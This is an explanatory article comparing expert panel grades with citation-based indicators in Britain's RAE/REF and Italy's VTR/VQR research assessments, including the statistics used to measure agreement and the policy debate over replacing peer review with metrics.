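# Agreement between peer review and bibliometric indicators in research assessment

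## What panels grade, what citations count and how agreement is measured

In a national research assessment, a country periodically grades its universities' research, usually to decide how much public money each will receive. The two main methods are peer review, in which experts in a subject read the work and judge it, and bibliometric assessment, which scores an article by how often later publications cite it or its journal. Britain has relied mainly on peer review since its first exercise in 1986, which became the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) and, from 2014, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Italy started in 2006 and now runs the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR, "evaluation of research quality"), which mixes the two methods. Researchers can therefore compare expert grades with citation counts for the same publications, and since 2022 they have made similar comparisons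 with machine-made grades.

The practical question is about cost. If citations gave the same answer as expert panels, a country could save most of the cost of reading. There is a lot to read: according to Technopolis, the consultancy that costed the 2021 REF, panels reviewed 185,594 outputs from 157 universities. (An output is a single piece of submitted research, usually a journal article.)

Reading outputs accounts for only a small part of the cost, though. In *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*, the British research funder UK Research and Innovation put the whole exercise at £471 million, including £24 million for panel members' time. That is 5% of the total, or at most about £130 per output, since the panels did more than read outputs. The funding bodies spent another £17 million, and the universities spent the remaining £430 million on preparing their submissions.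 Times Higher Education reported that £284 million went on work at subject level, mostly the hours of senior academics who chose which researchers, outputs and examples of impact to submit. A citation formula would remove the need to choose outputs only if it were applied to everything a university publishes.

The exercise also costs only about 3 to 4% of the funding allocated on its results, according to UKRI. So an indicator that moved 4% of that funding to different universities would shift as much money as the most it could save.

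### Stars and what they are worth

The REF divides research into subject areas called units of assessment, each with its own expert panel. For the next round, the guidance in REF 2029 (2025), which the REF team finalised in November 2026, sets up 34 of these panels under four main panels. Outputs will count for 55% of the overall result, down from 65% in 2014. The rest depends on the research environment and on effects outside academia, which citations do not measure.

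Panels judge each output for originality, significance and rigour, and award it up to four stars. The official definitions from REF 2014 run as follows:

- Four stars: world-leading quality.
- Three stars: internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards.
- Two stars: recognised internationally.
- One star: recognised nationally.
- Unclassified: below that standard, or not research as the REF defines it.

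These definitions leave a good deal to the reader's judgement. The *Main Panel B supplementary criteria*, written for the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, add that four-star work should show evidence of, or potential for, qualities such as setting an agenda or having a major influence on a field. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria*, a table for staff, describes four-star work as "outstandingly" novel and three-star work as "significantly" novel. Two careful readers could easily give the same paper different ratings on that basis. A star also did not have to mean the same thing in physics as in history. According to REF 2029 (2026), all four main panels did not agree on shared criteria and quality definitions until November 2026.

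The REF does not publish grades for individual outputs. Each university receives a quality profile for each subject, showing the percentage of its work at each level. A physics department might learn that 30% of its outputs were graded four stars without learning which ones.

Funding depends on the profile, and mainly on its top grades. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, examined the funding year 2017–18, when the Higher Education Funding Council for England distributed £685 million based on the 2014 grades for outputs. They estimated that a four-star output brought in roughly £10,000 a year and a three-star output roughly £2,000. Lower grades earned almost nothing. The difference between four stars ("outstandingly") and three ("significantly") was therefore worth about £8,000 a year per output, so a method that got the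 average grade right but blurred that boundary would still misallocate money.

### The Italian classes

The Italian agency ANVUR, which runs the VQR, sorts outputs into classes and gives each class a score. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) gives the scales for two rounds. In the 2004–2010 round, an article could be Excellent (1 point), Good (0.8), Acceptable (0.5) or Limited (0). In the 2011–2014 round, the classes were Excellent (1), Elevated (0.7), Fair (0.4), Acceptable (0.1) and Limited (0). ANVUR added up the scores to rate departments and universities.

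Articles were classed either by a formula or by reviewers. In the sciences, engineering and medicine, the formula combined an article's citations with an indicator for its journal, and it assigned the class when the two agreed. When they conflicted, as with a much-cited article in a little-cited journal, reviewers assessed the article. Reviewers also assessed books, book chapters, articles in journals outside the citation databases, and nearly everything in the humanities and social sciences. The exception was economics and statistics, where the panel scored journal articles using its own ranking of journals.

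The Italian reviewers used what ANVUR calls informed peer review, in which they knew who the authors were and which journal had published the article, and might see citation data. Two members of the subject panel each chose an anonymous reviewer, then decided the final class together. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) analyses material from 2011–2014, in which each reviewer scored an article from 1 to 10 on each of originality, methodological rigour and impact, giving a total between 3 and 30.

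Informed review complicates any comparison with metrics because a reviewer who knows that a paper appeared in a famous journal, or has seen its citation count, may rely on that knowledge when grading. If so, some of the agreement between the grade and the indicator comes from the indicator's influence on the reviewer.

### What a citation count can reflect

A citation is a reference from one publication to an earlier one. Raw citation counts are hard to interpret. Researchers in some fields write long reference lists and publish quickly, while in others an important article may collect only a handful of citations in several years. Older articles have also had longer to collect citations. Analysts therefore divide an article's citations by the average for articles from the same field and year. If a cell biology paper has 30 citations and the average is 30, its field-normalised score is 1.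 A mathematics paper with 6 citations, where the average is 3, scores 2 and so counts as more heavily cited.

The result depends on how the field is defined. Traag and colleagues used the subject categories that the Web of Science, a large citation database, assigns to journals. Traag and Waltman used about 4,000 much smaller fields, which an algorithm had built from citations between articles. An article in a rarely cited specialty within a highly cited discipline can score poorly under the broad definition and well under the narrow one.

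Averages can also mislead because a few articles attract a huge share of all citations. If a department has nine articles that score 0.5 and one that scores 15.5, its average is 2, twice the norm for its fields, even though nine of its ten articles fall well short of that norm. The top-10% share avoids this problem by measuring the proportion of an institution's articles that are among the most cited tenth of their field and year. This department's share is 10%, which is what one would expect of an ordinary department. Traag and Waltman chose this indicator partly because, like the share of four-star outputs, it measures how much work passes a high threshold.

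The ratio of four-star outputs to top-10% articles varies by subject. For the 2014 REF, Traag and Waltman found 0.57 four-star outputs for each top-10% article in clinical medicine and 1.18 in mathematics. They suggest that some panels set stricter conditions for four stars than others.

Journal indicators rate an article by the journal that published it. The best known, the impact factor, is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. Traag and colleagues calculated a version that averages the field-normalised scores of everything a journal published in a given year. Such an indicator is available at once, even for an article too new to have been cited, but it gives the best and worst papers in a journal the same score.

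A citation count shows that other researchers noticed an article and found a reason to mention it, which has some bearing on its significance. It is a much weaker guide to rigour, since researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and a careful study on an unfashionable question may find few readers. Citations also take time to accumulate. In the Italian analysis, counting stopped at the end of 2015, so an article from 2014 had at most two years to be cited. A panel may give credit for an article's potential to change a field, which no citation count can yet show.

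Citation databases miss some of the work that panels grade. Universities submitted 190,962 outputs to the 2014 REF, and Traag and Waltman could match 133,469 of them to the Web of Science. Coverage was 90–95% in the natural sciences but only about 10–30% in the arts and humanities, where much of the research appears in books. Agreement between citations and panel grades can hardly be measured in those subjects, because most of the work has no citation data in the database.

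### Correlation and kappa

Most British studies report agreement as a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, expresses each university's citation score and panel score as distances from their respective averages, in standard deviations. The coefficient is the product of these two distances, averaged over all universities, and lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the two scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means no straight line helps to predict one score from the other. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in one score that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half.

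A formula's scores can correlate perfectly with a panel's even if every score differs. If a formula gave every university exactly ten percentage points more four-star work than its panel did, the correlation would be 1. Traag and Waltman object that correlations give little sense of how large the differences are, which matters to a university that could lose money.

When graders sort articles into classes, as in Italy, one can simply count how often they choose the same class. The trouble is that two graders will sometimes agree by luck, and more often when one class is very common. If each of them calls 90% of articles excellent and picks them at random, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes this effect:

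kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Imagine that a citation formula rates 60 of 100 articles excellent and a panel rates 50 excellent. They agree that 38 are excellent and 28 are not, so their agreement is 66%. The formula alone rates another 22 excellent, and the panel alone another 12. If each had assigned the same number of excellent grades at random, we would expect both to rate 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the articles excellent and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% not excellent. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32, which means that the improvement over chance is about a third of the maximum possible. Baccini and colleagues, following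 published guidelines, treat values below 0.40 as weak at best.

With more than two classes some disagreements matter more than others. Confusing Excellent with Good is a smaller mistake than confusing Excellent with Limited, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for the near miss. Suppose the graders in the example split their "not excellent" articles into good and limited ones:

| | Panel: excellent | Panel: good | Panel: limited | Total |
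|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: excellent | 38 | 18 | 4 | 60 |
| Formula: good | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Formula: limited | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They now agree exactly on 58 articles. Chance would give 40, so ordinary kappa is 0.30. Another 34 articles are one class apart. If each of these counts as half an agreement, observed agreement rises to 75%. Chance agreement also rises, to 59%, because random graders produce near misses too. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.41, or 0.39, which is almost a third higher than ordinary kappa even though the grades are the same.

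Baccini and colleagues call the choice of weights completely subjective. ANVUR reported results with two sets. With four classes, the linear weights fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.67, 0.33 and 0 as the distance between the classes grows. Each of the agency's own "VQR-weights" equals 1 minus the difference in score between the two classes. Excellent against Acceptable therefore has a weight of 0.5, while Good against Limited has a weight of only 0.2, although both pairs are two classes apart. Baccini and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, but there is a logic to penalising a disagreement by the number of points at stake. Kappas calculated with different sets of weights are not directly comparable.

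### Two reviewers as the yardstick

Whether 0.32 is a good result depends on how well two experts would have agreed about the same 100 articles. If two experts typically reach 0.80, the formula is a poor substitute for an expert, but if they reach 0.30, it differs from an expert's opinion no more than a second expert would. Agreement between reviewers is therefore the baseline for judging any replacement, and it can be low. In the two Italian rounds, weighted kappa between the two reviewers of an article was about 0.27 and 0.24.

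Traag and Waltman knew of no study that had measured how far reviewers in Britain's 2014 REF agreed with one another, and they had no access to grades for individual outputs. They point out that repeating the whole exercise on the same publications with different experts would not have produced identical results.

To make the comparison fair, Traag and colleagues randomly chose one of each article's two reviewers as the reference, then measured how closely the other reviewer's score and the citation score each matched it. They did not use the average of both reviewers because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. The citation score would then have been compared with a more reliable reference than the second reviewer was, giving it an unfair advantage. Averaging over all of a university's articles can raise agreement for the same reason.

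A metric that matches the baseline may still make different mistakes from a second reviewer. One expert's harsh mark may be offset by another's generous one, whereas a citation formula will consistently undervalue articles on neglected topics. But the baseline also shows that reviewers disagree with each other, so the panel's grade can't be assumed to be correct. When a formula and a reviewer put an article in different classes, either may be wrong, and a second reviewer might well choose a third class.

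## Britain, 1986 to 2015: from department rankings to The Metric Tide

The University Grants Committee, which then distributed public money to British universities, ran the first national assessment in 1986. It faced budget cuts and wanted a more transparent way to share out the remaining money. The committee published one of four ratings, from "outstanding" to "below average", for each university's work in a subject. For almost thirty years, therefore, anyone comparing ratings with publication data had to compare whole departments.

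### Departments and their citations

The first two comparisons appeared in 1988, and Traag and Waltman describe both in their survey of this literature. Ivor Crewe compared politics departments' ratings with their publication records and found a close but "far from perfect" relationship. Carpenter and colleagues studied physics and chemistry departments using an influence score, which gives more weight to citations from influential journals. A department's total influence correlated with its rating at 0.63 in physics and 0.77 in chemistry, but its average influence per paper correlated at only 0.22 and 0.34.

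So the ratings correlated much more strongly with a department's total output of influential work than with the influence of its typical paper. Big departments have high totals, and in later rounds they also tended to get better ratings. Size alone could therefore have produced some of the agreement between ratings and totals.

The 1992 exercise, the first to carry the name RAE, prompted at least seven studies. The information scientist Charles Oppenheim published two of them, on library and information management in 1995 and on anatomy, archaeology and genetics in 1997. He compared the ratings with both total citations and citations per member of staff, and nearly all the correlations were between 0.7 and 0.8. The exception was anatomy, where the correlation for citations per head was only about 0.5. Because citations per head also correlated strongly with the ratings in the other three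 subjects, department size did not account for the agreement there. In 2002, Smith and Eysenck reported that average citations in psychology correlated with the ratings at about 0.9 in both the 1996 and 2001 rounds.

*Citation Counts* (Mahdi, D'Este and Neely, 2008) tried to cover the whole 2001 RAE rather than one or two subjects. Universities had submitted 203,743 outputs, of which 141,789 were journal articles, and the three researchers found citation data for 112,201 of these in the Web of Science. They counted the citations each article received within five years of publication, averaged them for each department, and checked whether these averages ranked departments in the same order as the RAE. They left out departments with fewer than 20 matched articles, and then subjects with fewer than 20 remaining departments, which left 28 of the 68 subjects.

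The rank correlations, which compare the order of departments and ignore the distances between them, ran from 0.82 in clinical laboratory sciences to −0.10 in sociology. In ten subjects the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. Poor coverage explains some of these cases, since the Web of Science included only about 60% of the articles from history, politics and sociology. But it included 94% of those from electrical engineering, 90% from mechanical engineering and 83% from civil engineering, where the correlations were only 0.29, 0.19 and 0.04. Mahdi and colleagues suggest that engineers do not cite much. An average civil engineering article had about 4 citations, against 32 for one in biology, so a few more citations could easily change a department's position.

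The choice of indicator also made a large difference. For the 2008 round, Kelly and Burrows found a correlation of 0.91 between the panel's grades for sociology departments and the share of each department's publications that appeared in top journals. Allen and Heath did the same for politics and got about 0.85, where Mahdi and colleagues had found 0.17 with citations. Some studies of this kind used regressions with several predictors, which raises the figure, but probably not enough to explain gaps this wide. The correlations don't show why the journal measure matched the grades so closely. One explanation is that publication in a selective journal already reflects the judgment of editors and referees, who come from the same community as the panel. Another is that panel members took the journal's name as a guide to the article's quality.

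Until 2008 it was also unclear how far a rating was supposed to reflect the size of a department. The 2008 round replaced overall ratings with quality profiles, which do not depend on size. In 2013 Mryglod and colleagues used these profiles to compare peer review with citations in seven subjects, first without and then with department size taken into account. Average citation scores, normalised by field, correlated with average grades at about 0.34 in history and engineering and at up to about 0.6 in biology and chemistry. Total citation scores correlated with the average grade multiplied by the number of staff at about 0.9 in every subject.

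### The same correlation, opposite advice

Traag and Waltman put the typical result at about 0.6 to 0.7 in subjects where citation data are usable. They found it odd that researchers drew such different advice from it. For business and management, Thomas and Watkins obtained 0.68 with a journal-based score and considered that high enough for the RAE to use metrics. Taylor, who found 0.80 to 0.88 in business, economics and accounting, agreed. Mahdi and colleagues found 0.78 in business and management but still advised against replacing the RAE with metrics. Mryglod and colleagues also thought 0.7 was too low. Several researchers who had studied the 1992 round proposed a compromise in which the panel would start from a citation ranking and then revise it.

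A correlation of 0.7 can support both readings. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.7, they will rank two randomly chosen departments in the same order about three times in four. At 0.9, they will do so about six times in seven. Whether it matters that a formula reverses a quarter of the pairs depends on how much money is tied to the ranking and on how many pairs a second panel would have reversed. Traag and Waltman object that these authors had no common standard for calling a correlation high or low.

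Thomas and Watkins had also looked at a single subject, in which citations or journals worked fairly well, whereas Mahdi and colleagues were judging a scheme for the whole country, and by their count only about a fifth of their subjects showed close agreement. Mahdi and colleagues also had objections that would have applied however strong the correlation was. If every article needed five years to collect citations, an assessment in 2013 could not consider anything published after 2008. And if citations brought in money, academics would have even more reason to write mainly for other academics. They did not want to keep the RAE either, because they thought its administrative burden was excessive and its effects on academics' behaviour were increasingly harmful.

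### The plan to replace the RAE and the pilot of 2008–09

By the time Mahdi and colleagues published, replacing the RAE had become government policy. In the March 2006 Budget, the government announced that it expected to assess research mainly by metrics after a final RAE in 2008. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which had to design the replacement, consulted universities on the new Research Excellence Framework in November 2007. A leaflet for researchers, *Bibliometrics and the Research Excellence Framework (REF)* (2008), promised a single framework for all subjects with "greater use of quantitative indicators", a phrase vague enough to allow for panels.

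HEFCE tested the idea in a pilot before committing itself. According to its *Report on the pilot exercise to develop bibliometric indicators* (2009), HEFCE recruited 22 universities and research institutes and chose 35 subjects in which the main citation databases covered at least 40% of the research. It analysed articles from 2001 to 2006 and counted their citations up to 2007.

Much of the pilot went into deciding which papers belonged to a department, a question that the correlation studies had mostly been able to skip. HEFCE tried three methods. It first took every paper that carried a university's address and assigned it to a subject according to the journal. This required little from the universities, but a mathematician's paper in a biology journal counted towards biology. HEFCE then used all the papers by the staff whom each university had entered for RAE 2008. This tied papers to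 departments, but many universities had no complete record of their staff's publications, and the larger ones had trouble telling apart authors with the same name. The third method used only the six most cited papers by each of these researchers.

Participating universities generally thought that this last method best reflected the quality of their research, because its results came closest to those of the RAE panels. HEFCE warned against choosing a method on those grounds, because the two exercises differed in scope and criteria.

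The pilot also exposed a weakness in field-normalised scores. One of its indicators was the share of a department's papers cited more than twice as often as the world average for their field and year. In a field where recent papers average 0.4 citations, a single citation lifts a paper from zero to two and a half times the average. HEFCE concluded that citation data are less robust, and so less useful, in fields with such low citation rates.

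The pilot concluded that citation indicators were "not sufficiently robust at this stage to be used formulaically" or to replace expert review, although panels could usefully consult them. The expert groups advising HEFCE had reached a strong consensus on the same view. HEFCE had not said how closely the indicators would need to agree with panels to be good enough, so the pilot left open what evidence might change HEFCE's position.

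### A new review with article-level data

In April 2014, before the results of the first REF came out, the universities and science minister David Willetts announced an independent review of metrics in research assessment, with support from HEFCE. James Wilsdon, a professor of science and democracy at the University of Sussex, chaired it. His steering group included the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, the head of evaluation at the Wellcome Trust (a large medical research charity), and two specialists in citation analysis, Mike Thelwall and Paul Wouters. They held workshops, received 153 written submissions and published their findings in July 2015.

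REF 2014 had by then put the pilot's advice into practice. According to *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), 11 of the 36 panels asked for citation counts, which came with typical citation rates for each field. Under the rules, these panels had to rely mainly on their own reading and could not consult journal impact factors or other journal indicators. They also had to consider whether citation data might disadvantage some groups of staff, a question that HEFCE (2011) had examined with data from the pilot. Panel members told the review team that they had used the counts for borderline cases and that few grades had changed as a result.

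HEFCE's analysts did the statistical work for its review, *The Metric Tide* (2015), and published it as a supplementary volume. They used the anonymised grade of each individual output, which no earlier study of the British exercises had done. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis because the detailed grades no longer existed by the time the REF results came out.

The analysts could link 149,670 of 191,080 outputs, or 78%, to data from the publisher Elsevier, which owns the Scopus citation database. They needed a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that most journals now give each article, to make the link. In clinical medicine and physics 99% of outputs had a DOI, compared with 41% in law, 37% in history and 17% in classics. Books account for much of the difference, but even among journal articles only 64% in law and 66% in classics had one. Even in well-covered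 subjects, outputs without data differed from the rest in how often they received four stars, so anyone designing a formula could not assume that the two groups were equally good.

Elsevier supplied 15 indicators. The table gives rank correlations between eight of them and the panels' grades, first for all outputs and then for the oldest and newest.

| Indicator | All years | Published 2008 | Published 2013 |
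|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rank (SCImago) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Journal citations per paper, adjusted for field | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Article's citation percentile in its field | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Article's field-normalised citations | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Google Scholar citations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Raw citations (Scopus) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Readers on Mendeley, a reference manager | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
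| Tweets | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

These figures are far below the 0.6 to 0.7 of the department studies. The limit of five possible grades explains very little of the gap. When thousands of outputs share a grade, even an indicator that put them in perfect order could not reach a correlation of 1, but given how the grades for 2008 outputs were distributed, the maximum would still have been about 0.92.

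Newer articles have had less time to collect citations, but this can only partly explain why the citation indicators did worse for 2013 than for 2008. The correlation between journal rank and the grades also fell by half, and a journal's rank is available as soon as an article appears. Panel members grading an article from 2008 may have already known how their field had received it and taken this into account. If so, the agreement between citations and grades for older articles partly reflects hindsight.

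### Predicting which outputs get four stars

Because most of the money goes to four-star work, HEFCE also asked how well each indicator could identify it. Panels had given four stars to 5,040 of the 21,060 outputs from 2008. For raw citations, the analysts looked for a threshold that would select about the same number of outputs. They arrived at 41 citations, which 4,930 outputs had reached.

| | Panel: four stars | Panel: lower grade | Total |
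|---|---|---|---|
| 41 or more citations | 2,495 | 2,435 | 4,930 |
| Fewer than 41 | 2,545 | 13,585 | 16,130 |
| Total | 5,040 | 16,020 | 21,060 |

The panels had given four stars to 50.6% of the outputs that the formula selected, a share HEFCE calls the precision. The formula selected 49.5% of all four-star outputs (the sensitivity). Picking outputs at random would have given a precision of 24%, so using citation counts roughly doubled it. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35. For all years together, precision and sensitivity fell to about 40%.

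Precision rises to 81.5% and sensitivity to 78.7% when the formula only separates three- and four-star outputs from the rest, using a threshold of seven citations. But panels had given at least three stars to 76% of the outputs, so random selection would have been almost as precise.

Median citations rose with the grade, from 4 for one-star outputs to 8, 17 and 40 for two, three and four stars. Unclassified outputs were the exception, with a median of 15 and a higher mean than three-star outputs. Panels left an output unclassified if it was poor, but also if the researcher who submitted it had not contributed enough. These counts are therefore weak evidence for HEFCE's interpretation that poor work can attract many citations, perhaps because other researchers criticise it. The most cited unclassified output and the most cited four-star output each had 2,264 citations. They were probably the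 same paper, which two of its authors had submitted separately.

### Differences between subjects

The overall figures combine subjects with very different results. Both HEFCE and Mahdi and colleagues calculated rank correlations with raw citation counts, so their results can be set side by side. The first column of figures is for departments in RAE 2001, and the others are for individual outputs from 2008 in REF 2014. Some subjects' boundaries changed between the two rounds; psychology, for example, absorbed psychiatry and neuroscience.

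| Subject | Correlation, departments | Correlation, outputs | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.79 | 0.61 | 52% | 83% |
| Business and management | 0.78 | 0.29 | 40% | 19% |
| Psychology | 0.73 | 0.41 | 48% | 57% |
| Biological sciences | 0.72 | 0.59 | 63% | 77% |
| Physics | 0.69 | 0.61 | 51% | 87% |
| Economics | 0.68 | 0.33 | 79% | 17% |
| General engineering | 0.55 | 0.24 | 31% | 24% |
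| Civil engineering | 0.04 | 0.27 | 48% | 32% |
| History | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| Sociology | −0.10 | 0.13 | 30% | 8% |

In the sciences, the correlation is only moderately lower for single outputs than for departments. In business and management, it drops from 0.78 for departments to 0.29 for single outputs. Citations could rank business schools in much the same order as a panel did, but they predicted poorly which of the schools' articles the panel would rate highly.

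The precision and sensitivity columns understate how well citations could perform, because HEFCE seems to have applied the same threshold of 41 citations in every subject. In clinical medicine, where citations are plentiful, raw counts had a precision of 48.8% and a sensitivity of 93.3%, so the threshold produced almost twice as many four-star ratings as the panel did. In mathematics it produced fewer than half as many as the panel, and in economics about a fifth as many. A separate threshold for each subject would have avoided these mismatches. The citation percentile, which adjusts for field, did better in clinical medicine, with a precision of 74.7% and a sensitivity of 64.7%.

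That precision and the 75% for tweets about art and design were the highest in HEFCE's summary of the best subject for each indicator, but the tweets missed 84% of the four-star outputs in art and design. HEFCE concluded that even in the best case one prediction in four was wrong, and that no single indicator could replace the panels.

Economics is a special case, in which the panel's grades correlated at 0.75 with the rank of the journal but only at 0.33 with the article's own citations. The rules forbade panels to consult journal indicators, but economists generally know which journals in their field are the hardest to get into. The panel may have relied on this knowledge or valued the same qualities as the journals' referees.

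Some of the agreement may also come from panel members looking at citation counts. The panels that saw the counts included economics and the medical and biological panels, where the correlations were among the highest. If members looked at them only in borderline cases, as they told the review, the effect was probably small, but HEFCE's figures cannot confirm this.

### Early-career researchers and women

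HEFCE also checked whether panels treated groups of researchers differently when their outputs had the same indicator values. The analysts modelled an output's chance of getting four stars from its indicators, then added the sex and career stage of the researcher who submitted it.

In the social sciences, early-career researchers' outputs were less likely to get four stars than established colleagues' outputs with the same indicator values. Economics and social work accounted for this result. In the physical sciences and engineering, women's outputs were less likely to get four stars than men's. When HEFCE looked at each subject separately, the difference for women was significant in psychology, computer science, architecture and economics. Most subjects showed no significant difference for either group.

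HEFCE said these results might point to problems for women and early-career researchers, but did not say whether the panels had marked women's work down or the indicators had overrated it. Other evidence in the review counts against the second explanation. Wilsdon and colleagues cite Cassidy Sugimoto and colleagues, who studied about 5.5 million papers and found that in the most productive countries, papers with women in the leading author positions received fewer citations than those with men. If citations undervalue women's work, a woman's paper should on average be slightly better than a man's with the same number of citations, and panels should have graded it higher.

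Respondents to the review had mostly worried about bias from metrics rather than from panels, and 24 submissions raised concerns that metrics would harm women, early-career researchers and other groups. A formula might well harm women by giving their papers lower scores. But it would have treated papers with the same score equally, which the panels apparently failed to do in a few subjects.

### Arguments beyond the statistics

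Wilsdon and colleagues also argued that strong agreement would be necessary but not sufficient for replacing panels, because the REF not only divides money but also holds universities to account for public funds and allows them to compare themselves with each other.

Wilsdon and colleagues expected researchers to change their behaviour once their funding depended on a number. Their best example came from Australia, where the government had tied part of universities' funding to how many publications they produced. Linda Butler found that publications rose sharply, especially in journals that were easier to get into, while the citation impact of Australian research declined. Wilsdon and colleagues also feared that researchers would form "citation clubs" to cite one another, or split their findings into as many papers as possible.

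The Metric Tide had too little evidence to support preferring panels on the grounds that metrics distort research. The Australian formula rewarded quantity, and a formula based on citations per paper would not create the same incentive. The report described the evidence on gaming of specific indicators as fairly undeveloped, and acknowledged that expert panels also distort behaviour. British researchers had changed when they published to suit the RAE, and in one survey nearly half of the managers questioned thought the 1996 round had hindered interdisciplinary work. The argument for panels depends on metrics distorting research more than panels do, and in 2015 nobody had compared the two directly.

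The argument from uneven coverage is stronger. Data existed for only 17% of outputs in classics, so no citation formula could have covered the whole REF. But Britain could have used metrics in the sciences and panels elsewhere, as Australia did. Claire Donovan, who had studied the Australian system, warned the review that dividing subjects this way could create tension and a perceived hierarchy among them.

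Another question was whether academics would accept the results. Most of those who gave evidence were sceptical of a larger role for metrics, and respondents insisted in 26 submissions, half of them from learned societies, that metrics must not replace peer review. A sizeable minority disagreed, including the University of Southampton, which argued that metrics could be fairer than panels because anyone can check the calculation. Wilsdon and colleagues listed many faults of peer review: it is slow and expensive, and reviewers are inconsistent, favour prestigious institutions and often miss errors and even fraud. They nevertheless called it "the least worst form of academic governance we have". Acceptance matters in a system that distributes hundreds of millions of pounds, but it doesn't show that a method is accurate, since academics might trust a method because they are used to it.

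The Metric Tide also expressed doubt that metrics would save much money. Universities had spent considerable effort checking and correcting the citation data for REF 2014, and some had added to their costs by starting to use citations when choosing what to submit. Most of that work would remain even if a formula did the grading, as long as universities still had to choose which staff and outputs to submit.

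The central recommendation of *The Metric Tide* was that "metrics should support, not supplant, expert judgement". The report considered three designs for the next REF and favoured keeping the panels and gradually giving them more data. It rejected using metrics alone because of concerns about coverage, bias and likely effects on behaviour. It also rejected holding a full peer review perhaps every ten years, with cheaper assessments by metrics in between. If a university's result changed between a peer review and a metrics assessment, nobody could tell whether its research had changed or only the method. A follow-up review revisited these recommendations in 2022.

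### No second panel

HEFCE treated the panel's grade as the right answer. When an output's citations predicted a different grade, HEFCE counted the prediction as false. Usually at least two panel members had read each output and settled on a score, discussing it where necessary. But the data contained only the final score, so HEFCE could not see how often the members had initially disagreed, or estimate what other members would have decided.

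HEFCE's figures support the review's claim that metrics gave significantly different outcomes from peer review, but they cannot show that the outcomes were worse. Citations identified 50% of the outputs that the panel rated four-star. That would be a poor result if a second panel had picked 80% of the same outputs, but a respectable one if it had picked only 55%, and the figures are compatible with either.

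The article-level results also do not show how much the differences would have mattered to a university. Wilsdon and colleagues considered article-level data a more robust test than comparisons of departments. Traag and Waltman later objected that it was the wrong test, because the REF exists to assess and fund institutions.

Experts may agree little with each other. Measured by kappa, pairs of Italian reviewers agreed less closely than citations did with the British panels' judgments. The comparison is loose, because the scales differ and panel members who talk to each other may well agree more than reviewers who work alone.

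## Italy, 2001 to 2020: articles graded by both experts and formula

The Italian agency ANVUR recorded the separate grades that two reviewers gave the same article, which HEFCE's data lacked. It also graded thousands of these articles with a citation formula, so researchers could compare the formula's grades with the reviewers' grades, and the two reviewers' grades with each other. Italy's first assessment, the Valutazione Triennale della Ricerca (VTR, "three-year evaluation of research"), had used no formula, but two groups of researchers compared its grades with citations and came to opposite conclusions.

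### Two readings of the VTR

The VTR covered research from 2001 to 2003. Universities could submit only one output for every four researchers. At least two outside experts reviewed each output, and a panel then decided its grade, worth 1, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2 points. A university's score in a field was the average for its outputs in that field. In 2009 the government began using these results to distribute 7% of universities' ordinary funding.

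In *The first Italian research assessment exercise*, Franceschet and Costantini (2011) compared the grades with citations in ten fields. They sorted each field's articles into quarters by number of citations and correlated the quarter with the grade. The rank correlations ran from 0.19 in industrial engineering to 0.40 in physics. In biology, an article graded excellent had more citations than one graded limited in 88% of pairs, but more than one graded good in only 68%. The figures might have been higher if universities had also submitted ordinary work. Panels graded 52% of the physics submissions excellent and only 1% limited, which left little variation in grades for citations to predict.

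Correlations were mostly higher for averages across whole institutions, ranging from 0.32 in civil engineering and architecture to 0.81 in physics. Franceschet and Costantini treated the reviewers' grades as a reliable measure of quality and citations as an approximation of it. They recommended using both in the next round, because counting citations is cheap enough for a country to assess much more of its research.

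In *National research assessment exercises*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2011) wanted to replace peer review in the sciences altogether. They assumed that citations and reviewers were equally good at evaluating a single publication, citing Franceschet and Costantini, whose correlations of 0.19 to 0.40 offer little support. They complained mainly that the panels had read less than 9% of what universities published in eight scientific fields, and that universities had often failed to submit their most cited work. They built their own ranking from everything in the Web of Science, scoring each university by its share of the country's most cited tenth of publications, divided by its share of the country's researchers.

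This ranking was very different from the VTR's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.58 in biology but only 0.18 in physics and 0.13 in earth sciences. Universities moved by an average of 20 to 31 percentile points, depending on the field. In earth sciences and in medicine, the university that came first in the VTR came last in this one.

In physics, the same expert grades correlate at 0.81 with one citation measure and at 0.18 with another. This is probably because Franceschet and Costantini counted citations to the articles the reviewers had read, while Abramo and colleagues counted highly cited papers per researcher across a university's whole output. A department with a few outstanding physicists and many unproductive ones could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Small submissions also made the VTR's rankings erratic. The University of Sannio tied for first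 place in mathematics and computer science because the panel graded its only submitted output excellent.

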